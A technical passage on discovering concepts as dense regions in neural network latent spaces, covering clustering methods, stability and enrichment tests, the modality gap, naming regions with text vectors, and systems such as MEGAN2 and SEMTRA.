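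On Caltech101-20 (2,386 pictures in 20 classes), clustering accuracy was 44.5 per cent with single items and 72.6 per cent with balls averaging two items. Larger balls did worse. Purity rose much less, from 78.5 to 81.9 per cent, which suggests that the balls mostly brought together classes that had been split across several clusters. The method had the best accuracy on four of seven datasets. Balls of two items are useful for training but much too small to be concepts.

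### Partitions: k-means and vector quantisation

K-means starts from k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. With k = 3, the best solution divides the twelve images into the six animals, the four cars with the bicycle, and the soup. A person would readily call these groups "animals", "vehicles" and "food", but the sofa dog and the bicycle lie in nearly empty parts of the circle, and the "food" region contains only one image. With k = 2, the best solution groups the soup with the vehicles.

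Vector quantisation also assigns every vector to the nearest of a fixed set of centres, called a codebook, but a neural network learns the codebook. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain text classifiers and language models. Each token's vector passes through a small adjusting layer and is then replaced with one of 400 codebook vectors. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the adjusted vectors from these replacements. K-means supplies the initial codebook, and during training each entry moves towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it. All tokens with the same codebook vector make up one "latent concept".

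The codebook method's main advantage is that it uses less memory. The comparison method, LACOAT, uses hierarchical clustering, which stores the distance between every pair of tokens. LACOAT needed about 300 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and ran out of the 512 gigabytes available before reaching 300,000. The codebook method needed about 50 gigabytes for 300,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues compared the quality of the concepts by having three language models rank them by how well they explained a classifier's predictions. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, hierarchical clustering had the best average rank seven times, the codebook four times and k-means once. The codebook beat k-means in ten of the twelve. No people ranked the concepts, and for the codebook and k-means they report the best of three random seeds, which gives both methods an advantage. Hierarchical clustering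 still looks like the better choice when the data fit in memory.

A dense region can matter to a classifier while containing little that a reader would call a concept. In the examples that Yu and colleagues print, some k-means clusters consist largely of punctuation marks and function words, which the paper describes as dominating the dense parts of the space. Yet removing the k-means direction from the vectors hurt a classifier more than removing the hierarchical one in all twelve comparisons. Yu and colleagues used token vectors from models without contrastive training, so punctuation may be less prominent among whole-sentence vectors.

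### Testing whether a region is real

All of these algorithms can produce regions from random variation. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* proposes clustering many random subsets of the data and trusting the solutions that recur. To apply this to a single region, one can find the most similar region in each run and record their overlap, which is the number of resampled items in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Judging regions individually makes sense because some clusters in a dataset may be stable while others are not, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out.

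In the example, deleting any one image leaves both regions at radius 5 in place, minus that image, but the region of three dogs at radius 2.5 disappears if any of its images is deleted. *Clustering Stability* (2010) warns that if the data hardly change, the algorithm returns the same answer every time, so the agreement is uninformative. Deleting only the soup image, for instance, would make almost any radius look stable.

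K-means and codebook learning depend on where the centres start, so a region that appears with only one random seed is probably an artefact of the starting positions. DBSCAN has no random start, so repeating it on the same data provides no new evidence. A harder test for any method is to retrain the encoder with a new seed and check whether the same inputs cluster together again.

Getting the same clustering on repeated runs does not prove that the data contain clusters. *Clustering strategy and method selection* gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with two centres cuts the rectangle in half almost identically every time, although the points form no clusters.

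The remaining check is to run the whole procedure on data without clusters. If twelve images fell at random on the circle, each would have a 3.6 per cent chance of being a core point at radius 5, so the expected number of core points is 0.43, compared with nine in the real example. For an encoder's vectors, a single bell-shaped cloud with the same spread as the real vectors in each direction is a stricter comparison than an even spread over the sphere. The even spread is too easy a comparison because real inputs vary in far fewer directions than the vectors have coordinates.

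In an untrained ResNet152 with random weights, Doimo's thesis reports roughly 50 to 100 density peaks in every layer it examined. The images have some structure, and random layers preserve part of it. The number of peaks is therefore weak evidence that training has produced concepts, especially as the number depends on how density is estimated. At the input layer, estimating density from 30 neighbours gave 4 peaks, and an adaptive method that used fewer neighbours gave 49. However, Lowe and colleagues found that clusters from random networks hardly matched the labelled classes in any of their 26 datasets.

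### What the noise label leaves out

Researchers often discard noise points. *EmbGen* (2026), a method that reassembles text collections to teach language models, runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 100 and excludes every noise point from the later steps. A topic with 80 documents cannot form its own cluster under that setting, however close together its vectors are, so *EmbGen* excludes those documents unless they join a larger cluster.

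Lowe and colleagues note that the points HDBSCAN discards as noise typically come from all the true classes, and that scoring only the rest would test the method on easier images. They therefore counted noise as its own class, and HDBSCAN then ranked last among the methods they compared. This scoring is harsh on an algorithm designed to leave points out, but excluding noise would inflate its score by removing hard cases. In the running example, DBSCAN at radius 2.5 finds a region containing only dogs but misses two of the five dogs in the data. One of them is the dog on the sofa, and discarding it would hide that this encoder separates dogs by their surroundings.

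## Measuring what members share and naming it

A dense region shows which inputs get similar vectors, but not which property makes them similar. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 200 clusters, made by applying k-means to the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model. Of these, 59 contained only special symbols and pieces of words. Others contained only capitalised words, only adjectives or only words ending in "-ing", although many did seem to group words by meaning. RoBERTa's training was not contrastive, but the same problem can arise with a contrastive encoder, so what the members of a region share has to be measured separately.

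### Counting attributes

When the data have labels, counting is enough. For a region with the set of members R, an attribute that the set of items A carries, and a dataset of N items,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{\text{precision}}{|A|/N}$$

Purity is the precision of the region's most common label. Lift compares precision with the attribute's base rate, its share of the whole dataset, so a lift of 1 means that the attribute is no more common inside the region than elsewhere. The five images on grass from the running example (four dogs and a sheep) give these values:

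| Attribute | Precision | Recall | Base rate | Lift | Chance of a random set doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5/12 | 2.4 | 1 in 792 |
| Animal | 1.0 | 0.83 | 6/12 | 2.0 | 6 in 792 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5/12 | 1.9 | 36 in 792 |
| Is a picture | 1.0 | 0.42 | 12/12 | 1.0 | certain |

Precision alone would give "is a picture" as high a score as "grass", and lift corrects this. But lift can exaggerate rare attributes. If 1 per cent of all images contain a frisbee and 5 per cent of a region's images do, the lift is 5, even though 95 per cent of the region's images have no frisbee. Low recall matters less, because contrastive encoders often split a class into several clumps, and a region that contains only dog photographs is still a region of dogs even if it holds just a tenth of them.

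### Chance and the number of attempts

The last column of the table comes from an enrichment test. If a of the N items carry the attribute, the probability that a random set of r items contains at least k of them is

$$P = \sum_{i \ge k} \binom{a}{i}\binom{N-a}{r-i} \Big/ \binom{N}{r}$$

There are 792 ways to choose five of the twelve images. Only one consists of the five images on grass, so the probability for "grass" is 0.13 per cent. For "dog", 35 of the choices contain exactly four dogs and one contains all five, which gives 4.5 per cent.

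These probabilities are valid only for an attribute chosen in advance. Suppose a researcher tries 100 unrelated attributes, each carried by five of the twelve images at random. The chance that at least one fits the region perfectly is 12 per cent, and the chance that at least one covers four or more of its members is 99 per cent. With ten regions to try as well, the chance of at least one perfect fit rises to about 72 per cent, if the attempts are independent. Adjusting the radius until a region fits a label also makes a chance match more likely.

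A simple correction multiplies each probability by the number of attributes tried. The corrected probability for "grass" stays below the usual 5 per cent threshold for up to 39 attributes, but the one for "dog" exceeds it with two or more. With more data, the researcher can choose the attribute using one half and test it on the other.

Large datasets have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes significant. In a region of 10,000 images, an attribute with a 5 per cent share and a 4 per cent base rate has a lift of only 1.25, yet chance would very rarely produce that difference. A small probability therefore means little unless the lift is reported with it.

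### Shared directions

Without labels, we can look for directions in latent space that the members share. Puścian (2026) does this for SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP, in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*. The method expresses each image patch's vector as a combination of a few others and groups patches that can be built from one another. Principal component analysis then finds a few perpendicular directions for each group. If these are the columns of a matrix U, the squared length ‖Uᵀh‖² measures how much of a vector h lies in the group's subspace. For a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions and a ten-dimensional subspace, this value would be about 0.013.

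On the example circle, a single direction at 14.4 degrees captures 99.7 per cent of the squared length of the images on grass. This high percentage shows only that the images are close together, since any tight group lies mostly along its own average. Subtracting the average first leaves the directions in which the members differ, and these give new information.

The whole dataset can also share a direction. The average cosine similarity between SigLIP's text tokens was 0.625, and it fell to 0.000 when Puścian removed the two strongest directions. Before that, almost any small random set of tokens would have seemed to have something in common. A subspace doesn't come with a name, and the obvious name can be wrong. In one photograph of a cyclist, the subspace that contributed most to the prediction "vehicle" covered the rider's body instead of the bicycle frame.

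### Correlations among input features

Stresec and Gonçalves (2025), in *LAVA*, go back to the input data. Their method spreads probe points through the latent space and takes the n items nearest to each. Within each neighbourhood, it computes the strength of the rank correlation between every pair of input features, such as two pixels or the activity of two genes. It then looks for modules, which are patterns of correlation that recur in many neighbourhoods, by fitting

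$$\hat C_{ij} = \max_m \; P_{im} M_{mj}$$

where Ĉᵢⱼ approximates the correlation of feature pair j in neighbourhood i, Mₘⱼ is the strength of that pair in module m, and Pᵢₘ is the presence of the module in the neighbourhood. The formula takes the maximum over modules because correlations do not add up in any meaningful way.

On handwritten digits, one module recurred among the 3s, 5s and 8s and another among the 4s, 7s and 9s. A second test used about 225,000 kidney cells, each described by the activity of 1,000 genes. One of the nine modules was more present in neighbourhoods with more cells from patients with chronic kidney disease, although the diseased cells formed no visible cluster. The correlation was only 0.28. Stresec and Gonçalves give it a p-value below 0.01, which probably overstates the evidence, because the neighbourhoods overlap and cells from one donor all carry the same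 diagnosis. In an enrichment test, 21 biological pathways were over-represented among the module's genes, including the response to DNA damage.

LAVA detects features that vary together among a region's members, not features they all share. If every image in a region shows grass, "grass" does not vary there and cannot correlate with anything. LAVA also ignores any feature that has the same value in more than 75 per cent of a neighbourhood, so in the region of dogs on grass it would ignore both "grass" and "dog". It is better suited to finding, for example, that members with longer shadows also have darker lawns. Most of its tests used UMAP maps, so they provide little evidence about contrastive encoders.

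### The nearest text vector

With an encoder that puts words and images in one space, one can quickly name a region by averaging its members' vectors and picking the name whose text vector is most similar to the average. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) name single neurons this way in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens takes the image crops that activate a neuron most strongly, averages their vectors in a CLIP-style model (about 30 crops are enough), and compares the average with a list of names. The same method could use a region's members in place of the crops.

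SemanticLens subtracts an empty text's similarity to the neuron from each name's similarity to it. The amount subtracted is the same for every name, so it cannot change which name scores highest. But the neuron gets a name only if the highest-scoring name is more similar to it than the empty text is.

This threshold proved useful when Dreyer and colleagues examined an image classifier. For some neurons that mattered for recognising an ox, no name on the list was a better match than the empty text. Manual inspection linked these neurons to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. Without the threshold, each neuron would have received whichever wrong name scored highest. A region that follows an unexpected property can be misnamed in the same way, since the property is unlikely to be on anyone's list.

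### The gap between image and text vectors

Image and text vectors share a space but occupy separate parts of it. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues call this separation the modality gap. They measured it in CLIP, whose vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, using 5,000 photographs and their captions. The centres of the image and text vectors were 0.82 apart. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports gaps of 0.77 to 1.13 in six encoders, with the widest in SigLIP and SigLIP2.

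Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. An untrained network already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different weights have different cones. Contrastive training then fails to bring the cones together. But a gap can also form when the starting weights are the same. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two image encoders identical weights and trained them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, their vectors overlapped at the start and separated almost immediately. Mager and colleagues argue that separate encoders can reduce the similarity of negatives just by moving the two sets of vectors apart. When they also drew negatives from the anchor's own modality, the gap shrank, and classifying images by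 the nearest class name became more accurate on all four of their image benchmarks.

The effect on naming follows from some simple algebra in *Hide and Seek* (2026), which treats each vector before normalisation as the average for its modality plus an offset for its content. If the averages are m_text and m_img, a name has the offset v and a region has the offset x, then

$$(m_{\text{text}} + v)\cdot(m_{\text{img}} + x) = m_{\text{text}}\cdot(m_{\text{img}} + x) + v\cdot m_{\text{img}} + v\cdot x$$

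Only v · x measures how well the name fits the region. The term with m_text is the same for every name, so it doesn't affect the ranking of names for a single region. The term v · m_img distorts the ranking because it favours names that suit images in general. For example, let m_img be (3, 0) and x be (0, 1), and give "dog" the offset (0, 1) and "photograph" the offset (0.5, 0.2). The sum of v · m_img and v · x is 1.7 for "photograph" and 1 for "dog", so "photograph" ranks higher, although v · x alone is 0.2 for "photograph" and 1 for "dog".

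*Hide and Seek* subtracts the average text vector, estimated from a large set of generic words. This helps find images that match a given name. Naming a region requires subtracting the average image vector instead.

Subtracting both averages does not reliably improve results. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that its effect on CLIP's accuracy at choosing class names ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points on flowers to a gain of 4.1 on satellite pictures, when the names appeared in phrases written for each dataset. Just shifting the image and text vectors towards each other can make results worse, because the model then chooses a few names far too often.

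Captions also describe some things more often than others. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) confirms that contrastive image-text models favour objects over attributes, and traces both this bias and the modality gap to captions containing less information than images. A photograph of a dog on a lawn probably has a caption about the dog. The text vector nearest to the region of images showing grass could therefore be "dog", even though "grass" describes the members better.

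### Names from language models and from people

A language model can name a group without choosing from a fixed list. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) includes a prompt for naming clusters of tokens inside another model. The prompt contains the tokens, the words that the other model predicts after them and up to four example sentences, and requests a label of two to six words for what the tokens have in common. Because the prompt assumes that the tokens have something in common, a fluent label is weak evidence that they do, as a name from a person would be.

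*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to choose among several suggested names for a cluster. A language model proposes phrases based on the cluster's most prominent terms, and the system ranks them by their closeness to the centre of the cluster's document vectors. The modality gap does not interfere because the names and documents are both text. However, the ranking relies on the same encoder that may have grouped the wrong documents together.

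A name based on a sample can miss part of the region. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in the language model GPT-2 that had two kinds of examples, one almost 50 times as common as the other. At that ratio, a random sample of seven examples would miss the rare kind about 87 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 5 per cent would take around 150 examples. Foote clusters a neuron's examples before naming them, so that each kind gets its own description. The equivalent for a region is to sample from its edges and smaller clumps as well as its centre.

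People who name the same group often choose different levels of generality. In one study, one annotator named a group of texts about sport "Sports champions" and another named it "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players". Neither name is clearly wrong, but they imply different members.

### Testing a name on new items

In the test from *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), an annotator reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a group and writes a name for it. The annotator then rates how well each of seven other documents fits the name, from 1 to 5. These documents range from typical of the group to marginal, and one has almost no connection with it. If the name captures what the members share, the ratings should follow the scores that the clustering method gave the documents.

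The study covered 48 groups, half from Wikipedia articles and half from summaries of bills in the US Congress, with at least four annotators for each group. Three methods had produced the groups, including BERTopic, which clusters sentence vectors, and a 2003 method based on word counts. Hoyle and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On groups built from Wikipedia's own category labels, agreement reached 0.80, so people can do the task when a group is coherent. The clustering methods' groups scored 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia but only 0.31 to 0.37 on the bills. Because annotators applied names they had chosen themselves, some of the disagreement may come from the names rather than the groups.

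On the Wikipedia articles, scores from the older method, based on word counts, followed the human ratings more closely than scores from BERTopic, which uses sentence vectors. For several BERTopic groups, the correlation with human ratings was negative. Evidently, a region of sentence vectors can look coherent to the person naming it even when its scores tend to rank documents in the opposite order from people's ratings.

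A language model can stand in for the annotators. In individual ratings on the Wikipedia data, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a 56 per cent chance of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen person, and on the bills it had a 65 per cent chance. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) automates the whole test for clusters of short biographies. A language model names each cluster, and then a language model uses only the name to identify which biographies belong to it.

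The result depends on which outsiders the test includes. If the test contains only the five images on grass, the cars and the soup, "animal" and "grass" both pick out the members perfectly. If the dog on the sofa is added, "grass" still does, but "animal" also fits the dog, which isn't a member. A good test therefore needs near misses, which are items just outside the boundary and items elsewhere in the space that fit the name.

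Checking only a cluster's members can show that its name is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a study of clusters in a language model, checked 30 random members from each of twelve named clusters. More than 90 per cent fitted the name in seven clusters, and fewer than 75 per cent did in one. If 27 of 30 fitted, the true share could still be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent. In a cluster named for months and seasons, the members that didn't fit included years and the word "date", so a broader name such as "dates" might have been better. A name that was too broad would have passed easily because the study checked no non-members.

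### Finding the intruder

An intruder test does not use a name, so a bad name cannot affect the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the test to 56 units of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many rarely active features. They showed a judge four text excerpts that activated a unit and one that did not, and asked the judge to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Human judges (the researchers themselves) averaged 65 per cent, and 78 per cent on the excerpts that activated the unit most strongly. A third of the units scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30. Scores from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

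These intruders were easy to spot because they did not activate the unit at all. In a harder version, all five excerpts activated the unit, but the intruder did so more weakly or more strongly than the others. The language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder at most 51 per cent of the time, and did no better than chance when the other four excerpts activated the unit weakly. Intruders from just outside a region's boundary would probably lower that region's score in the same way.

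Beating chance is also a low standard. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 141 units from a model that predicts molecular structures, with 24 to 54 trials each. Of these, 61 passed an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level. But with 54 trials, a unit can pass that test when the judge is right only about 31 per cent of the time, and if all 141 units were meaningless, about seven would still pass by luck. The study therefore counts a unit as interpretable only if the judge's accuracy is at least 50 per cent.

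In the running example, anyone would spot a car among four of the images on grass. Suppose the judge instead sees three dogs on grass, the sheep on grass and the dog on the sofa. The intruder is the dog on the sofa, but many people would choose the sheep. This mistake would show that the encoder groups these images by surroundings, while people group them by animal.

Dreyer and colleagues also propose measures that can be computed without human judges. Their clarity score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of examples. To measure polysemanticity, they split the examples into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. In user studies with more than 218 online participants, the computed measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. The region on grass has a polysemanticity of about 0.01. Adding the dog on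 the sofa raises it to 0.24, so the group may need two names.

The region on grass has a clarity of 0.996, but clarity measured in the same network that produced the region only restates how tight the region is. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this circularity by taking examples from one network and measuring their similarity in another. A researcher who finds a region in CLIP would likewise have to compute its clarity with a different encoder, preferably one trained on different pairs, since two encoders trained on the same captions may both group the sheep with the dogs.

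## Complete systems that read regions as concepts

A complete explanation system trains an encoder, draws regions in its latent space, identifies what the members of each region share, and presents the result to a user. These systems differ most in where their concepts come from. In some, people supply the concepts as labels before training, so a well-defined region for each concept shows that the training worked. Others apply labels only after the regions exist, so a match between a region and a label is evidence that the encoder learned the concept from the data.

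### Concepts that experts supply

Alfeo and colleagues doubted that ordinary training gathers a concept in one place, so they train for this directly. Their data are more than 650 test runs from Koerber Tissue, which makes tissue-paper machines. Each run has 11 features, such as the weight of the raw paper and the hardness of a rubber roller. The task is to predict whether the finished paper's bulk is low, medium or high. Experts supplied four concepts: the type of product (household towel or bathroom tissue), the number of layers (one to four), and the raw paper's sideways stretch and dry stretch ratio, each high or low.

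A separate network for each concept learns to place test runs with the same value of that concept close together. It uses the multi-similarity loss, which *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) introduced for image search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MS}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big[1+\sum_{p\in P_i}e^{-\alpha(s_{ip}-\lambda)}\Big]+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[1+\sum_{n\in N_i}e^{\beta(s_{in}-\lambda)}\Big]\right\}$$

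Here m is the number of anchors, Pᵢ contains anchor i's partners (items with the same label), and Nᵢ contains its negatives (items with other labels). The similarity s is the inverse of the distance between two vectors, and α, β and λ are constants. The usual InfoNCE loss uses one partner per anchor, but this loss allows many and pulls hardest on the distant ones. With α = 2, a partner at a similarity of 0.2 gets about four times the pull of a partner at 0.9. With β = 10, a negative at 0.6 gets about 20 times the push of a negative at 0.3. The pull fades once the partners' similarities are well above λ, and the push fades once the negatives' similarities are well below it.

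Each network returns five numbers per test run. Joining the four outputs gives a vector of 20 numbers, with one block per concept, and a final network predicts the bulk from this vector. Its accuracy averaged 78.2 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent for a system that passed on only the probability of each concept value. Alfeo and colleagues call this comparison system "Concept Activation Vector", a name that usually refers to directions in latent space.

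To measure how much the prediction depends on a concept, they shuffle its block among the test runs, so that each run gets five numbers from another run. They repeat this for all 16 combinations of intact and shuffled blocks. They then rescale the accuracies within each group of combinations that have the same number of intact blocks, and average over the combinations in which the concept's block is intact.

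| Concept | Experts' rating | Importance, joined vectors | Importance, comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product | major | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| Number of layers | major | 55.7 | 74.9 |
| Dry stretch ratio | minor | 54.7 | 47.4 |
| Sideways stretch | minor | 52.7 | 40.7 |

Both systems rank the two major concepts above the two minor ones, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. With the joined vectors, the scores for the number of layers and the dry stretch ratio differ by only one point, and Alfeo and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores.

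The gap may be narrow because the blocks contain more than their own concepts. With three of the four blocks shuffled, the median accuracy was 65.4 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the comparison system. The block for the type of product has to distinguish only two values, so its five numbers have room for other information about the test run. Shuffling one concept's block can therefore leave traces of that concept in the other three.

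The same group, Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, applied a similar idea to sleep recordings in *Building neural networks’ latent space to extract instance-based explanations for sleep staging*. They start from XSleepNet, a network that assigns each 30-second segment of a night's recording to a sleep stage. They normalise the vectors that feed into the final classification and train with the sum of a classification loss and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss treats segments of the same stage as matching, so the concepts are again supplied, here as sleep-stage labels.

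After training, they use k-medoids, a variant of k-means whose centres are actual data points, to find typical segments of each stage. They use a support vector machine to draw borders between the stages, and the segments that define those borders serve as the borderline examples. A third method estimates which parts of the signal influenced the network's decision.

For a typical segment of NREM2 sleep, the method highlighted theta waves and a K-complex, a pattern that sleep experts associate with this stage. For a segment on the border with NREM3, it highlighted delta waves, which are typical of NREM3. The typical segments came from the middle of a sleep stage, and the borderline ones came from transitions between stages. The labels don't mark transitions, so this result is more informative than finding one region per stage. But XSleepNet also takes the neighbouring segments as input, which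 may be enough for it to detect a transition.

The contrastive term lowered the classifier's accuracy from 83.9 to 81.5 per cent but raised its sensitivity from 78.6 to 81.5. If sensitivity is an average over the stages, as is usual, the new network did better on rare stages and worse on common ones. K-medoids worked best with four clusters, one for each stage except waking. Gagliardi and colleagues had removed the waking segments to reduce noise in the latent space, so it is unclear whether waking forms an equally tidy region.

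### Concepts discovered as dense clusters

In *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, Teufel and Friederich (2024) look for dense clusters in a contrastively trained space and treat each cluster as a concept, without giving the network a list of concepts. This is very close to a search for semantic granules. Their network takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and predicts a property of the whole graph.

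They begin with MEGAN, an earlier network that explains its predictions with masks. A mask gives every node an importance between 0 and 1. MEGAN produces several masks for each graph, one per channel. In a task about solubility in water, for example, one channel marks the atoms that lower solubility and another marks those that raise it. The graph's vector in channel k is

$$h^{(k)} = \sum_i V_{ik}\,H_i$$

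where Hᵢ is the vector of node i and Vᵢₖ is its importance in that channel.

Treating clusters of these vectors as concepts depends on two assumptions:

1. The vector depends only on one part of the graph, here the part that the mask highlights. Two molecules that share this part get the same vector, however much they differ elsewhere.
2. Distance reflects structure, so parts that differ only slightly get nearby vectors.

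If both assumptions hold, the graphs in a dense cluster share a similar part, though they may look quite different as a whole. MEGAN roughly satisfies Assumption 1, because nodes with an importance near zero add almost nothing to the sum. It generally violates Assumption 2, because its training arranges the vectors to suit the prediction. For instance, a network that sorts graphs into three classes tends to form three clusters, even if each class contains many different structures.

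Their modified network, MEGAN2, adds a projection head to each channel. The head turns h into a longer vector and scales it to length 1. Without these heads, every channel's vector is a sum of the same node vectors, so rearranging one channel disturbs the others. Teufel and Friederich keep the heads after training, unlike SimCLR, and look for clusters in the heads' outputs, where the contrastive loss applies directly.

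The program applies the InfoNCE loss to each channel separately. To create a positive pair, it removes every node whose importance is below a threshold, adds random noise to the mask, and then computes a second vector for the same graph. The other graphs in the batch are the negatives. The loss therefore rewards vectors that depend on the highlighted part and not on small changes in the mask.

Teufel and Friederich then use HDBSCAN to search each channel for clusters. For every member of a cluster, they measure how much the prediction changes when they leave out the channel, and they take the average change as the concept's contribution. This addresses Ghorbani and colleagues' requirement that a concept be important to the network.

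Each cluster also gets a prototype, the smallest graph that still resembles its members:

$$\mathcal{G}_{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{G}} |\mathcal{G}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z(\mathcal{G})\cdot\bar z \ge \epsilon$$

where |𝒢| is the number of nodes, z̄ is the average vector of the cluster and ε is the lowest permitted similarity. (The paper prints ≤ in the constraint, but its text asks for a minimum.) A genetic algorithm starts with the members' full graphs, deletes nodes and links at random, and keeps the best results. The prototype shows a reader the shared structure directly, without a name. But the constraint compares it only with its own cluster, so two clusters can have almost the same prototype.

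### Planted patterns and real molecules

Teufel and Friederich first tested the system on graphs with known patterns. The BA2Motifs dataset contains 1,000 random graphs, each with either a "house" or a ring of five nodes attached, and the network has to predict which. MEGAN2 classified every test graph correctly, and each cluster contained only houses or only rings. However, HDBSCAN found 14 clusters for the two patterns. The clusters differed in how the house or ring was connected to the rest of the graph.

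False negatives may have contributed to this. With only two patterns, on average at least half of an anchor's negatives contain the anchor's own pattern, and the loss pushes all of them away. Luthra and colleagues give a bound on how much such negatives can add to the loss. It is tiny for a thousand classes but 2.13 for two. Contrastive training may therefore be more likely to split concepts when a dataset has few of them.

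A second dataset, RbMotifs, has 10,000 graphs with coloured nodes. Two blue patterns lower the number the network has to predict, and two red patterns raise it. The estimated contributions were accurate: −1.1 for a blue-green triangle (true value −1), −2 for a blue-yellow star (true value −2), and −3 for a cluster of graphs with both patterns (true value −3).

Over five runs, the original MEGAN produced 7.8 clusters on average and MEGAN2 produced 18.6. Each of the two colours can appear in a triangle, a star or both, which makes six combinations if we ignore repeated patterns. The original MEGAN's average is much closer to six, although Teufel and Friederich mark a higher number as better in their results table. The number of clusters from MEGAN2 also had a standard deviation of 4.1 between runs, so some of its divisions are probably unstable.

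The molecular results are harder to score but more interesting, since nobody planted the patterns in the data. One dataset has about 6,500 molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. In the channel for mutation-causing molecules, the clusters included nitro groups, systems of several aromatic rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides. In 2005, Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had linked all of these to mutations. The other channel had clusters for trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups, which Kazius and colleagues had named as possibly detoxifying. Two earlier methods for explaining graph networks had found the nitro group, and one of them also found carbon rings.

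This is good evidence that dense regions can match concepts that experts already use, because the labels covered only whole molecules. But Teufel and Friederich don't report how many of the 2005 study's 39 structures they failed to find, or how many clusters matched none of those structures. Haloalkenes also formed a cluster in both channels, so the system presented them as evidence both for and against mutation. Teufel and Friederich suspect the cause is MEGAN's assumption that pieces of evidence add up linearly. So a cluster can have a clear chemical identity even when its supposed effect on the prediction is doubtful.

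The analysis of solubility in water used about 10,000 molecules. Carbon chains and aromatic structures were among the negative influences, and hydroxyl and amine groups were among the positive ones, as chemists would expect. But amines formed two clusters, one for those at the end of a carbon chain and one for those attached to an aromatic ring.

Teufel and Friederich acknowledge that this contradicts Assumption 2. It also contradicts Assumption 1, since the same group of atoms gets different vectors in different surroundings. This probably happens because the network mixes information between neighbouring nodes before it applies the mask. Teufel and Friederich consider the result useful, because an amine's effect on a molecule depends on what it is attached to. A chemist would recognise "amine on an aromatic ring" as a concept. In BA2Motifs, the same sensitivity to surroundings split two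 patterns into 14 clusters that don't correspond to meaningful concepts.

The system also uses GPT-4 to generate possible explanations of why each prototype affects the property. In one case GPT-4 misidentified an aromatic amine as pyridine, in which the nitrogen is part of the ring. Such an error could easily mislead a reader who doesn't know chemistry.

To explain a new molecule, the system picks the cluster with the nearest centre. This rule has no maximum distance, so a molecule far from every dense region still gets a concept. Teufel and Friederich warn that estimating density requires a fairly large dataset, and they leave a user study to future work.

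### Rules from supplied attributes

*SEMTRA* (2026) also aims to turn latent vectors into concepts, but it starts with a list of attributes and doesn't look for dense regions. Its vectors come from a ResNet-101 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the paper describes no contrastive training. The vectors represent photographs of 50 kinds of animal from Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset that lists attributes such as "paws", "hunter" and "yellow" for each kind.

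A linear map first estimates the attributes from an image's 2,048 numbers. SEMTRA then divides each of 15 selected attributes into levels, groups images with the same levels into rough-set granules, and derives rules from those granules. To choose a cut-off θ for an attribute, it minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_H\,\tilde H(\theta) + (1-\lambda_H)\,\tilde p(\theta)$$

where H̃ measures how mixed the animal classes are on each side of the cut and p̃ is the density of images at the cut. Both run from 0 to 1. The density term favours cuts in sparse places, much as density-based clustering does, but SEMTRA measures density along one attribute at a time instead of in the latent space.

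The resulting 54 rules covered 86.4 per cent of the test images and gave the right animal for 40.7 per cent of those. A classifier that used the vectors directly was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The rules are meant to explain that classifier, but they matched its output on only 38.3 per cent of the images they covered. They can also be odd. One rule identifies zebras by low values for "hunter", "water" and "small" and particular levels of "jungle" and "yellow", but does not include stripes.

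The paper's own comparison suggests that avoiding dense places didn't help:

| How SEMTRA chose the cuts | Images covered | Agreement with the classifier | Correct, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mixture and density | 86.4% | 38.3% | 35.2% |
| Class mixture alone | 87.1% | 45.6% | 39.3% |
| Equal numbers of images | 74.7% | 31.3% | 23.2% |
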